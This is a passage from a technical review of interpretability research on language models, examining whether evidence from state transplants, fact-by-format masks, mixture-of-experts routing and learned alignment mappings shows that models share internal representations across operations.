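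Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) provide an example of the missing evidence in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct a story about beer and coffee whose correct answer was "coffee". Transplanting the last token's state between layers 34 and 52 from another story, whose answer was "tea", made the model answer "beer". The transplanted state referred to the drink mentioned first, and the model looked up that drink in the beer and coffee story. A copied answer or a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce "beer" so consistently.

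The best site on Qwen also varied. In the first experiment, the last prompt token was a control, and it failed. In a separate search over ten options, it scored highest, with 0.860 on held-out data compared with 0.247 for the runner-up. Lu and colleagues do not reconcile the two results.

It was harder to identify what controls the behaviour on reasoning tasks. Inserting a state improved verification in all 82 runs, but no single site passed the necessity and sufficiency tests. In problem solving, good interventions existed, but the best learned selector rarely picked them. It gained only 0.068, while an oracle that picked the best of several candidate interventions for each problem gained 0.422.

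### Three grades of evidence

Lu and colleagues sort their results into three grades.

| Grade | What it requires | Where they place it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-interface transfer | One fixed site passes the necessity and sufficiency tests, and wrong sites and random states fail | GPT-2 routing; Qwen routing as weaker support |
| Wider-interface transfer | Transfer works on held-out data, but misses the full standard, for example because it needs more sites | GPT-2 copying |
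| Partial control effects | A useful internal signal exists, but the controller is distributed or only partly identifiable | Qwen verification and problem solving |

The grades reflect how narrowly an intervention can locate a signal. None of them requires a second operation to read that signal, so even the top grade does not show that different operations share an interface.

### Selecting an operation and supplying its input

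If a prompt contains the numbers 5 and 3, changing the control state from "add" to "subtract" should change the answer from 8 to 2. This shows that one site can select either operation, but not whether both operations read the same copy of the 5. Network B could have a control unit that selects "double" or "add three", and a researcher could transplant that unit's state perfectly even though each operation reads its own copy of the number. A gated mixture could also have such a control unit, which would set the gate.

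Evidence for a selector also needs a control that uses the wrong operations. Shan took the difference between Qwen's states when it is asked for the previous and the next integer, and added it to the state on a prompt asking for the letter after *i*. This should shift the answer from *j* towards *h*. For the one candidate that passed both tests, it recovered 55% of the difference between the two operations, against about 3% for random directions. But a difference taken from the wrong pair of operations recovered 29%, so about half the effect was not specific to the intended change.

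The selector can also depend on how a prompt presents the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found, for example, that the vectors that make a model produce antonyms point in nearly unrelated directions depending on whether they come from open-ended or multiple-choice prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports more overlap between instructions and worked examples. Its transplants recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

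Testing a content state requires changing the stored information and then varying the operation. Shih and colleagues did this with models they had trained to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They edited the internal representation of one hidden bit, left the written text unchanged, and let the model apply the next move. The result followed the edited bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they swapped the next move, the result usually changed to match, which could not happen if the edit merely pushed the model towards one answer.

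This is much closer to evidence for a shared interface, but it doesn't rule out separate copies. Although the edit needed only one or two dimensions, a one-dimensional edit can also change both of Network B's copies at once. Shih and colleagues built their edit from average differences between states, and those differences would include every copy at that position.

### New questions and new operations

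Lu and colleagues report routing tests on held-out questions but, unlike Ma and colleagues, none on held-out operations. To test the GPT-2 selector on a held-out operation, a researcher would choose the site using only addition and subtraction, then check whether a donor for copying works there. Lu and colleagues' closest test applied one fixed procedure to two unrelated benchmarks on Qwen, where the transferred state recovered 3% and 10% of the donor's advantage.

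Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, did vary the operation. They found attention heads in Llama-70B whose queries encode a condition such as "is this a fruit?". Moving those queries into a prompt that asked for a vehicle made the model pick the fruit in the new list 86% of the time. Heads found on one selection task mostly worked on the others, but the condition itself transferred poorly when the task was to find the first or last match.

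Heads found on selection tasks failed to transfer the condition to counting. Ablating the heads for the basic selection task cut accuracy on that task from 100% to 22.5%, while ablating those found for counting left counting accuracy at 89.8%. When the question came before the list, moving the queries had almost no effect, because the model had already marked the matching items as it read them. A researcher who tested only selection, with the question always at the end, would have found a reusable state and missed both exceptions.

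## The same fact asked in different formats

Language models also store facts in their weights, and a user can ask for the same fact in several formats. "What is the capital of France?", "The capital of France is ___" and "True or false: the capital of France is Paris" call for different operations on the same fact. Elhelo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models keep separate encodings for separate formats. But a single store could also explain their behavioural results, and their method for finding separate encodings would miss a shared one.

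### When a fact becomes available

If a model uses one store to answer questions in every format, a fact should become available in all formats at the same time. Once the model can answer an open question with "Paris", the fact must be in the store, so the model should also be able to pick Paris from a list if it has learned to handle multiple-choice questions.

Elhelo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B Instruct, an open model whose developers released checkpoints saved during training. They put 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries and the headquarters of companies, into six formats. In three of them, the model produces the answer by completing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question. In the other three, it chooses by picking the right answer from four, picking the wrong answer from two, or judging a statement true or false.

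A fact *emerges* in a format at the first checkpoint where the model's average probability for the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeds 0.6. A format emerges when at least 25% of the facts pass that threshold. For fact $f$ and format $t$, the prediction is

$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\bar t),\ E(\cdot,t)\right)$$

where $E(f,t)$ is the training step at which the fact emerges in that format, $E(f,\bar t)$ is the earliest step at which it emerges in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the step at which the format itself emerges.

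Some pairs could not test the prediction, such as those that paired a fact with the format in which it first appeared. The prediction failed in 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs on the 7B model and in 50.3% of 1,074 pairs on the larger OLMo-3.1-32B. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the failure rate was similar on the 7B model but fell to 44.7% and 33.5% on the 32B model.

The prediction assumes that a fact is either in the store or not. Suppose instead that a single store holds each fact with a strength that grows during training, and that recognising an answer takes less strength than producing it. A fact might then emerge in multiple choice at step 100,000 and in sentence completion at step 400,000. The sentence completion format itself emerged at step 70,000, so this fact would count as a failure of the prediction even though both formats use the same store.

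Some of the results fit this explanation. The prediction held for 72.3% of the facts tested in multiple choice but only 31.9% of those tested in sentence completion. Facts that had emerged in a format where the model chooses an answer were available on time in other formats, excluding true-or-false questions, only 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts that had emerged in a format where it produces one. Elhelo and colleagues also suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge than producing one. Strength alone does not easily explain why facts that the model could already produce sometimes failed to appear in an easier format. But a format counts as learned even when up to 75% of the facts still fail in it, which could explain some of these cases.

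In their second test, they found that the log-probability of a correct answer is not the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format. In the final 7B model, the interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variance. The fact alone explained 35%, the format alone 3%, and differences between wordings 39%.

A single store can also produce an interaction. Suppose the model gives the correct answer for a well-known fact a probability of 0.99 in both multiple-choice and open questions, but for a weakly stored fact gives it 0.9 in multiple choice and 0.1 in open questions. Switching from multiple choice to open questions then leaves the log-probability unchanged for the well-known fact but lowers it by 2.2 nats for the weakly stored one. The test therefore rules out a simple sum of fact and format effects, which is a narrower hypothesis than a single store.

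### A mask for each fact and format

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the components behind each fact in each format. They studied OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. For each pair of fact and format they trained a *mask*, a selection of attention heads and MLP neurons, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spar}}$$

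For an open question about the capital of France, the *necessity* loss is low if switching off the selected components reduces the probability of "Paris" to chance. The researchers compute the *sufficiency* loss by replacing "France" with placeholder tokens such as "xx" and copying in the selected components' activations from the intact prompt. This loss is low if copying the activations restores the answer. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the mask small.

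The *specificity* loss penalises side effects on other capitals in the same format and on the same fact in other formats. For switching components off, the second part is

$$\sum_{t' \neq t} \left(p_{\mathrm{masked}}(f,t') - p(f,t')\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. A similar penalty applies if copying the activations restores the answer in another format.

On OLMo-2-7B Instruct, with countries and their official languages, switching off a mask lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89% of the baseline. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying the activations into the corrupted prompt recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. (A figure above 100% means accuracy ended slightly higher than on the intact prompt.) On Gemma-2-27B, the drops ranged from 10% to 93%, and accuracy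 elsewhere changed by at most 2%. The recovery test on that model had one clear exception, in which copying the fill-in-the-blank components for official languages also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions.

The researchers measured these effects on wordings they had not used in training and checked for side effects on other held-out facts, but they did not hold out any formats. The formats that a mask preserved were the ones it had been trained to preserve, so the result doesn't show that it would preserve a new one.

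### A store and its readers

Two small networks show why the masks cannot settle the question. Both store the fact that Paris is the capital of France and can use it to answer open questions and true-or-false questions. In Network C, unit $s$ stores the fact and passes it to two components, $r_1$ for open questions and $r_2$ for true-or-false questions. Each component handles only this fact in its own format. Network D has no $s$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ each store their own copy of the fact.

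| Intervention | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Set $r_1$ to zero | Only the open question fails | Only the open question fails |
| Copy $r_1$ into a prompt without "France" | Restores only the open question | Restores only the open question |
| Set $s$ to zero | Both formats fail | No such unit |

A mask trained for the open question in Network C would select $r_1$. It would avoid $s$ because switching off $s$ also damages true-or-false questions, which the specificity loss penalizes. The search therefore returns the same two separate masks for both networks. A verdict of Local would be wrong for Network C. Ma and colleagues' procedure made the opposite mistake on one of its small transformers.

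Elhelo and colleagues respond to a version of this objection. They argue that switching off the components should damage every fact in a format if they are a reader for that whole format, or the same fact in every format if they are a shared store. Neither happened, so they conclude that the components must be specific to both the fact and the format. They add that a reader this specific already encodes which fact it serves, so their conclusion holds whether the components are stores or readers.

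This rules out a general reader as an explanation of the masks, but it does not rule out a shared store elsewhere in the network, because training steered the masks away from one. The distinction also matters for editing, because correcting both answers would take one edit in Network C and two in Network D.

The lack of overlap between masks has a similar problem. The masks could not overlap in the main experiment, because the researchers trained the masks for each fact one after another and barred each mask from using components already taken. When they retrained the masks without this rule, the average overlap between the neurons selected for two formats (the number in both masks divided by the number in either) was 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. An overlap of 0.05 means that two masks of equal size share about 10% of their neurons. But the researchers kept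 the specificity loss, which discourages masks from including any neuron that matters in both formats.

A fairer search would train a mask to remove a fact from open questions and fill-in-the-blank questions, with no penalty for damaging other formats. If the fact also disappeared from true-or-false questions, which the mask was not trained on, that would be evidence of a shared component. Elhelo and colleagues do not report this test. Running their existing search on small models built like Network C would also show how often it wrongly returns Local.

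They did test what happens when a model reasons in writing before answering. On Gemma-2-9B, with landmarks and the countries they are in, switching off a format's own mask lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% for direct answers but by only 12% to 30% with written reasoning. Switching off the most damaging mask from another format lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. They conclude that reasoning draws on the encodings of several formats.

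Network C could behave the same way. If $r_2$ were switched off, the network could use $r_1$ to write "The capital of France is Paris" and then check the true-or-false statement against its own text. It would recover from the loss of $r_2$ but become dependent on $r_1$. The experiment is good evidence that written reasoning uses components tied to other formats, but those components could still all read from one store.

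### Different components can do the same work

A better baseline for the overlap of 0.05 would be the overlap between two masks trained separately for the same fact in the same format, not the overlap between random sets. Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many different sets of components could support one fact in one format.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence, using common tokens in some searches and rarer ones in others. As a baseline, they compared circuits from repeated searches at the same token frequency. In the largest model, these circuits had an overlap of 0.385, while circuits found with tokens of different frequency had an average overlap of 0.366. Because the two figures are so close, the low overlap between frequencies is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

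The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Connections found for only one frequency band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own. In the four larger models, transplanting a state from one band to another produced the donor's answer at least 94% of the time. Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialisation*, because the circuits differ without any reliable sign that their computations do.

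They also checked that their method could detect real separation. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised table, and kept six models that used different components for each rule. In those models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Unlike those circuits, Elhelo and colleagues' masks do not transfer well between formats. But the specificity loss penalises transfer, and Makou and colleagues' search did not. The comparison is also limited because changing the question format changes the operation, while changing how common the tokens are does not.

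In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that structurally different circuits are generally interchangeable. Mahale ran circuit searches with different settings on GPT-2 Small, using the task of choosing between two names. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Their agreement about which examples they got right was almost exactly at chance level (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

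This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it appears. At some sizes the circuits were only about 51% accurate, so many of their answers may have been guesses. At others they were about 95% accurate, which leaves few errors to compare. Cutting away different parts of the network could also cause unrelated errors even if the main mechanism were the same. Mahale compared only whether answers were right or wrong, whereas Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states.

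The answer also depends on the size of the components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. They compared the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit with the average drop from ablating another task's circuit. When the circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the two drops differed by only 0.7 percentage points under one search method and 5.4 under another. When they were made of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively.

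The same models therefore appear to share components across tasks when measured by MLP block, but to use separate ones when measured by neuron. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block without using the same information in it, which makes block-level sharing compatible with separate stores. Elhelo and colleagues' masks select individual neurons, and Li and Subramani's neuron-level results agree with theirs.

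But the neurons in a circuit also vary between examples of a single task. Li and Subramani found that neurons shared by the circuits of at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for whole heads and blocks. If two examples of addition can involve mostly different neurons, finding different neurons for two question formats is weak evidence that the model stores the fact in two places. Elhelo and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring each mask to work across several wordings.

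### One neuron that several questions depend on

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person, place or other entity across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They found neurons that could play the role of $s$. For 99% of the 200 entities they tested, the best candidate was in the first six layers. Geva is an author of both this study and the one on masks.

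When the researchers reversed the sign of the neuron for Barack Obama and tripled its activation, a recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed their checks for a selective effect. In a second test, they replaced the entity's name with "X", inserted an average entity state and activated the entity's neuron. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

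Elhelo and colleagues' training would steer a mask away from such a neuron, as it would from $s$. However, Yona and colleagues asked for different facts about the same entity, not for the same fact in different formats. The neuron may identify the entity as France while later components keep separate copies of its capital. The model would then have a shared interface for the entity and local channels for the fact. Yona and colleagues' evidence was also much weaker in other model families, and they chose the injection strength that worked best for each entity.

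### Stored facts and separate copies

A model can also store facts in its weights but be unable to retrieve them when questioned. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorised invented biographies with more than 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost none about the other half. It did better when the training text presented the facts in varied ways. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a simple model, stored facts can stay inaccessible in a new prompt format if fine-tuning covers too few of the templates that originally expressed them. A model that keeps its facts in a single store but can't always retrieve them would also fail the emergence test.

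Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that the main problem in large models is accessing facts they have already encoded. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it in at least one of two tasks that included the original Wikipedia context. They counted it as known only if the model could answer all four of their questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%.

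The definitions create much of this gap. If a model passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two 99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time. A second finding avoids this problem. When a question reversed the original direction of a fact, the models had more trouble producing the answer but no more trouble recognising it in multiple choice. This is hard to explain if the models had not stored the fact, though it doesn't show whether both formats used the same stored copy.

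Training can also favour separate copies of the same information. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained small models on English text written in several vocabularies, with unrelated tokens for the same words. The models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss than models trained with one vocabulary. This disadvantage disappeared when matching words were given the same starting representation. The models can therefore share information across vocabularies, but they did not learn to do so under ordinary training.

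Giving the models paired translations between the vocabularies did not reliably help. The models quickly learned to translate, but in one set of experiments with a 14.7-million-parameter model, the translations helped only when there were eight vocabularies.

Howe and Wingate also trained a 35-million-parameter model on facts about 15,000 invented people. When trained only on biographies, it recalled 83.8% of the facts in that format. Adding the same facts as questions and answers lowered that figure to 51.5% when the two formats used separate vocabularies, and to 18.8% when they shared one. Accuracy on the questions was close to 100% in both cases.

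If the two formats had shared one store, adding the questions should have taken little extra capacity. Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats competed for the model's limited capacity. They had chosen the number of people to make memorisation difficult for a model of this size, and they acknowledge that the effect may disappear in larger models. Their experiments suggest why separate copies could form in a model like OLMo, but the researchers did not look for such copies there.

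## Correct expert labels without causal effect in mixture-of-experts models

In most transformers, a researcher has to work out which components serve an operation. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces a layer's single MLP with several networks, the *experts*, and a *router* that picks a few of them for each token. This seems to make the researcher's task easier, because the router's choices label every token with the experts that processed it. However, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* that an expert that is active whenever the prompt asks for doubling does not necessarily do the doubling, even if the labels and the model's answers are always correct.

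### Experts, router and shared path

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, describe the design that underlies the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen model families. The router scores each expert for the incoming hidden state $h$, turns the scores into probabilities and activates the experts with the highest ones. Many models also have *shared experts*, which process every token. The layer's output is

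$$h' = \sum_{s} SE_s(h) + \sum_{e \in \mathcal{A}(h)} p_e(h)\, E_e(h)$$

The first sum covers the shared experts $SE_s$. In the second, $\mathcal{A}(h)$ is the set of experts the router selected, and $p_e(h)$ is the probability it assigned to expert $E_e$.

The *shared path* is everything that runs regardless of which experts the router selects, including the shared experts, the attention modules and the residual stream. Because the layer adds the selected experts' outputs to those of the shared experts, the router's choices do not show how much the selected experts contributed.

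### Two models with the same answers and labels

The proof constructs two models. Each receives a number $s$ and a request for one of $K$ operations, $F_1$ to $F_K$, and its router selects expert $i$ whenever the request is for $F_i$.

In the first model, the shared path computes $F_i(s)$ and every expert outputs zero, so the answer is $F_i(s) + 0$. In the second, the shared path outputs zero and expert $i$ computes $F_i(s)$, so the answer is $0 + F_i(s)$. Both models answer every request correctly and have perfect expert labels, so no test that uses only the answers and the router's natural choices can distinguish them.

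A researcher can tell the two models apart by forcing each to use expert $j$ while leaving the request unchanged. The first model still returns $F_i(s)$, because its experts add nothing, while the second returns $F_j(s)$. The *forced-route fidelity* is the fraction of trials in which the answer matches the forced expert's supposed operation. It is always 1 for the second model. For the first, it is the probability that $F_i(s)$ and $F_j(s)$ are equal.

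Wang and colleagues' experiments use four operations on the numbers 0 to 30, with results that wrap around after 30. Suppose the number is 3 and the request is to double it:

| Forced expert | Its supposed result | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Add 7 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Double | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Triple and add 5 | 14 | 6 | 14 |

The first model matches the supposed result in one row out of four, so its fidelity is 1/4. With $K$ operations, its fidelity is $1/K$ if the researcher chooses the forced expert uniformly at random, independently of the request and the number. If the researcher always forced the expert that the router would have chosen anyway, both models would have a fidelity of 1.

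The operations must also give $K$ different results for every number in the test, but these four do not. For example, "add 1" and "double" both give 2 for the number 1. Across the 31 numbers, pairs of operations coincide five times. If all requests and numbers are equally likely, these coincidences raise the fidelity of the first model, whose experts do nothing, to $1/4 + 10/496 = 67/248$, or about 0.27.

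A fidelity of 1 shows that the choice of expert determines the operation. As with GPT-2's control state, it does not show whether the operations read the same copy of $s$.

### How much experts contribute in trained models

Some trained layers partly resemble the first model. Li and colleagues studied a model with 498 million parameters, in which each mixture layer had two shared experts and 64 others. Removing a shared expert harmed the model's predictions much more than removing one of the others. Replacing the router's choices with random ones in an early or middle layer also did much less harm than it did in a similar model without shared experts. These tests measured average performance on text, so a particular operation could still depend heavily on one expert.

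The choice of experts may matter less when the router picks several at once. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examined 727 cases in which a model's selection had changed. The old and new selections' combined outputs pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.98, but even the most similar pair of dropped and added experts had an average similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10. If forcing a different expert barely changes the answer, the original expert may still have been active, with the new combination producing a similar output.

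Other experts have a clear effect. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking one expert lowered a target probability by 33.7% on prompts about time, and blocking another lowered it by 23.2% on prompts about geography. Blocking random experts changed nothing, but this is a weak control if the router had not selected them. Blocking a different expert that the router had selected would be a stricter test.

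Labels can also be equally informative in models whose experts are organised differently. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) compared a standard mixture, whose experts wrote to the same coordinates, with one that gives each expert its own output coordinates. Both had the same accuracy, and in both the router's choices carried about three nats of information about the hidden cause that the task depended on.

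### What a forced-route test still needs

A researcher can judge whether an expert performed its supposed operation only with a description of the model's state that includes everything the operation depends on. For example, a description that includes only register A cannot distinguish the earlier pair of prefixes whose B registers hold 2 and 9. If the operation copies B into A and reports the result, the correct results are 2 and 9, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 3.5 for one of the prefixes.

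The average error may hide this problem. If the two prefixes are equally common, the best single prediction is 5.5, with a mean squared error of 12.25. If the prefix with 9 makes up only 1% of cases, the lowest possible mean squared error falls to 0.49, but any single prediction still has a large error on at least one of the prefixes.

The test must also cover every expert in every kind of context the claim is about. Without further assumptions, a researcher cannot infer from other contexts what an expert would do in a context where it was never forced. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of trials needed. With four experts forced equally often, about 16,500 trials are enough to measure all four error rates to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If one expert is forced in only 1% of trials, the same guarantee requires about 413,000 trials.

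Testing a claim about one expert call requires a different intervention from testing a claim about a sequence of calls. For example, forcing a model to use expert 3 in four successive layers might make it double a number, even if forcing it to do so in any single layer would not.

### Forcing experts in small transformers

Wang and colleagues tested this on four-layer transformers that apply a series of the four operations to a starting number. All layers in a model shared the same four experts. One version learned only the task, with a small incentive to use the experts evenly. Another also learned to route each operation to an assigned expert. The last received additional examples in which the researchers forced every layer to use a given expert and trained the model to give that expert's result.

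The table gives averages over three training seeds. For the version without assigned experts, the researchers matched experts to operations in whichever way gave the best agreement.

| Training | Correct labels | Fidelity, all four layers forced | Fidelity, one layer forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 36% | 0.253 | 0.27 |
| Task and labels | 100% | 0.947 | 0.28 |
| Task, labels and forced examples | 100% | 1.000 | 0.33 |

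All three versions solved eight-step problems with almost no errors, even the task-only version, in which forcing experts did not select the intended operations. That version's experts still affected its answers. Forcing different experts in a related test produced different answers in 53% of comparisons, whereas in the first model of the proof the answer would never change.

The labelled version's results are strong evidence that its experts affect the result when forced together. The original request remained in the prompt, so the model could have ignored the forced experts and followed the request. In a related test that left out the expert for the requested operation, the model still gave the forced operation's result 93% of the time.

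With less training data, correct labels were a poorer guide to the experts' causal effect. A labelled model trained on 256 problems had perfect labels and got only 0.13% of final answers wrong, but its forced-route fidelity was 0.81. Wang and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, 0.37, for models trained on 64 problems. Those models got 96% of their final answers wrong, so they are not an example of a model with correct answers and labels but without the expected causal effect.

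Forcing the expert choice in only one layer gave much weaker results. Even after training with forced examples, only the first layer had a clear effect, with fidelities between 0.40 and 0.60. Later layers stayed at about 0.27, the score for experts that do nothing. Forcing one layer still lets the other three use the experts for the original request, which may restore the original answer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that selecting the "double" expert in all four layers makes the model double a number, but it does not show that one call to this expert performs the whole operation. A single call may do part of it.

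### Numbers the model had never doubled

An expert that performs "double" should also work on numbers that were never doubled in training. Wang and colleagues trained new models without 16 of the 124 possible pairs of number and operation. For example, they left out doubling for 7, 13 and 18 but kept it for the other 28 numbers.

The models trained with forced examples had a fidelity of 1 on familiar pairs but only 0.002 on the missing ones, below the 0.032 expected from random guessing among 31 numbers. They got ordinary problems wrong 98% of the time if the problem used a missing pair, and never otherwise. Control models trained on all the pairs had a fidelity of 1 on the same 16 pairs.

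The gap remained when the researchers used 97 or 251 numbers and withheld a quarter or half of the pairs. No model in this follow-up exceeded 0.0065 on the withheld pairs. The best result in any experiment was 0.13, in one run that withheld only four pairs.

These models may have memorised a table of results for each operation. If so, the effects measured on familiar pairs would still hold, but "performs doubling" would be too broad a description. The test held out only inputs to familiar operations, so it does not directly measure how the models handle unfamiliar operations.

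### When it pays to share an expert

Wang and colleagues also ask when using one expert in several places is worthwhile. Sharing here means that several calls use the same learned function, not that several operations read the same internal state. Their criterion measures economy, as description length does.

Their Theorem 1 considers $M$ linear functions that a system must learn from noisy examples. Learning each one separately gives an average squared error of $V$. Alternatively, the system can average the $M$ estimates and use the result everywhere. If the noise is independent, averaging reduces its contribution to $V/M$. But the shared function cannot match several different targets, which adds an error $B$, the average squared distance between the targets and their mean. Sharing therefore has the lower expected error if

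$$B + \frac{V}{M} < V \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad B < C = V\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

where $C$ is the reduction in variance. The exact result assumes equal amounts of data, equal noise and standardised, uncorrelated inputs.

With $V = 1$ and $M = 4$, sharing pays if $B$ is below 0.75. Suppose each function multiplies its input by a fixed number, the *slope*:

| Target slopes | V | B | Error if separate | Error if shared |
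|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, with four times the data | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

In the second row, the best solution is a third one, which shares one function between the targets with slope 1 and another between those with slope 3, and has an error of 0.50. The last row has the same targets as the first, but more data reduces the noise and makes separate functions the better choice.

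Sharing can also lower the average error while making the final answer worse. In another of their examples, three steps have target values of 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and the system combines them as $\theta_1 - 2\theta_2 + \theta_3$, which should give 3. With a noise variance of 1 in each estimate, sharing lowers the average squared error from 1 to 0.83. But sharing also makes the three estimates equal, so the combination is always 0. The squared error of the final answer is therefore 9, compared with an expected 6 for separate estimates.

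### Why economy does not show that a model shares

The criterion compares two designs that a researcher could build, but it does not predict which one training will produce. Ordinary training does not select a design by calculating $B$ and $C$. For instance, Howe and Wingate's models did not learn to share information across vocabularies, even though sharing would have lowered their loss.

Good performance also does not show whether a model shares experts across layers. Wang and colleagues compared models that used the same experts in every layer, models with separate experts in each layer, and models with no router. With plenty of training data, nine models made a single error in 294,912 eight-step problems. The separate design needed 10.5 million parameters, compared with 3.4 million for the shared one, but it still learned the task.

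With only 64 training problems, sharing reduced errors on individual steps by 3.5 to 7.7 percentage points in all ten pairs of models when each step started from the correct number. Final-answer accuracy showed no clear difference, but both designs scored close to chance, which left little room for a difference. With 96 problems, sharing reduced step errors in six pairs and increased them in four.

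Calls that use the same expert may still use it differently, because the expert's input can indicate which operation the prompt requested. One expert could use some of its neurons for "double" and others for "add 7", which would amount to local channels inside shared weights.

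## Learned mappings that can fit any algorithm to any network

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can at least see from the router which components to test. In other models, they have to find the part of a hidden state that represents a piece of information, and they often train a mapping to do so. But a flexible enough mapping can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm, including one in which every operation reads one shared variable.

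### Interchange accuracy in a two-unit network

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network's internal computation. A researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network, then makes matching changes to both. If the results agree for every such change, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes "and", which is true only if both inputs are true. The algorithm stores the first input in $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, then combines them. The network has two hidden units:

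$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

It answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which gives the correct answer for all four possible inputs.

Suppose a researcher pairs $V_1$ with $h_1$ and takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the donor. Copying $V_1$ from the donor changes the algorithm's output to "true". Copying $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network still outputs "false".

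*Interchange accuracy* is the fraction of such swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The swap above is the only mismatch among the 16 pairs of base and donor, so the accuracy is 94% even though the pairing is wrong. The algorithm's answer is "false" for 12 of the 16 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

The pairing fails because each hidden unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden state back by 20° gives two coordinates equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation, all 16 answers match.

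*Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns the rotation while keeping the network's weights fixed. The method rotates the hidden state, swaps some coordinates and rotates back, then adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers still use it on language models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high interchange accuracy to mean that the model faithfully implements the proposed algorithm.

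The main test in 2023 was *hierarchical equality*. The network receives two pairs of objects and must answer "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, written $(w = x) = (y = z)$. The proposed algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a trained network with 16 units per layer, the best learned rotation had an interchange accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.73 for the best pairing with individual neurons. In the third layer, rotations did no better than chance.

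Geiger and colleagues also tested the method on untrained networks. It could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Even a rotation can therefore find usable structure in a random network if the network is large enough.

### Why a perfect mapping always exists

A rotation is a restrictive kind of mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows the mapping to be any invertible function. It proves that, under five assumptions, such a mapping can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task.

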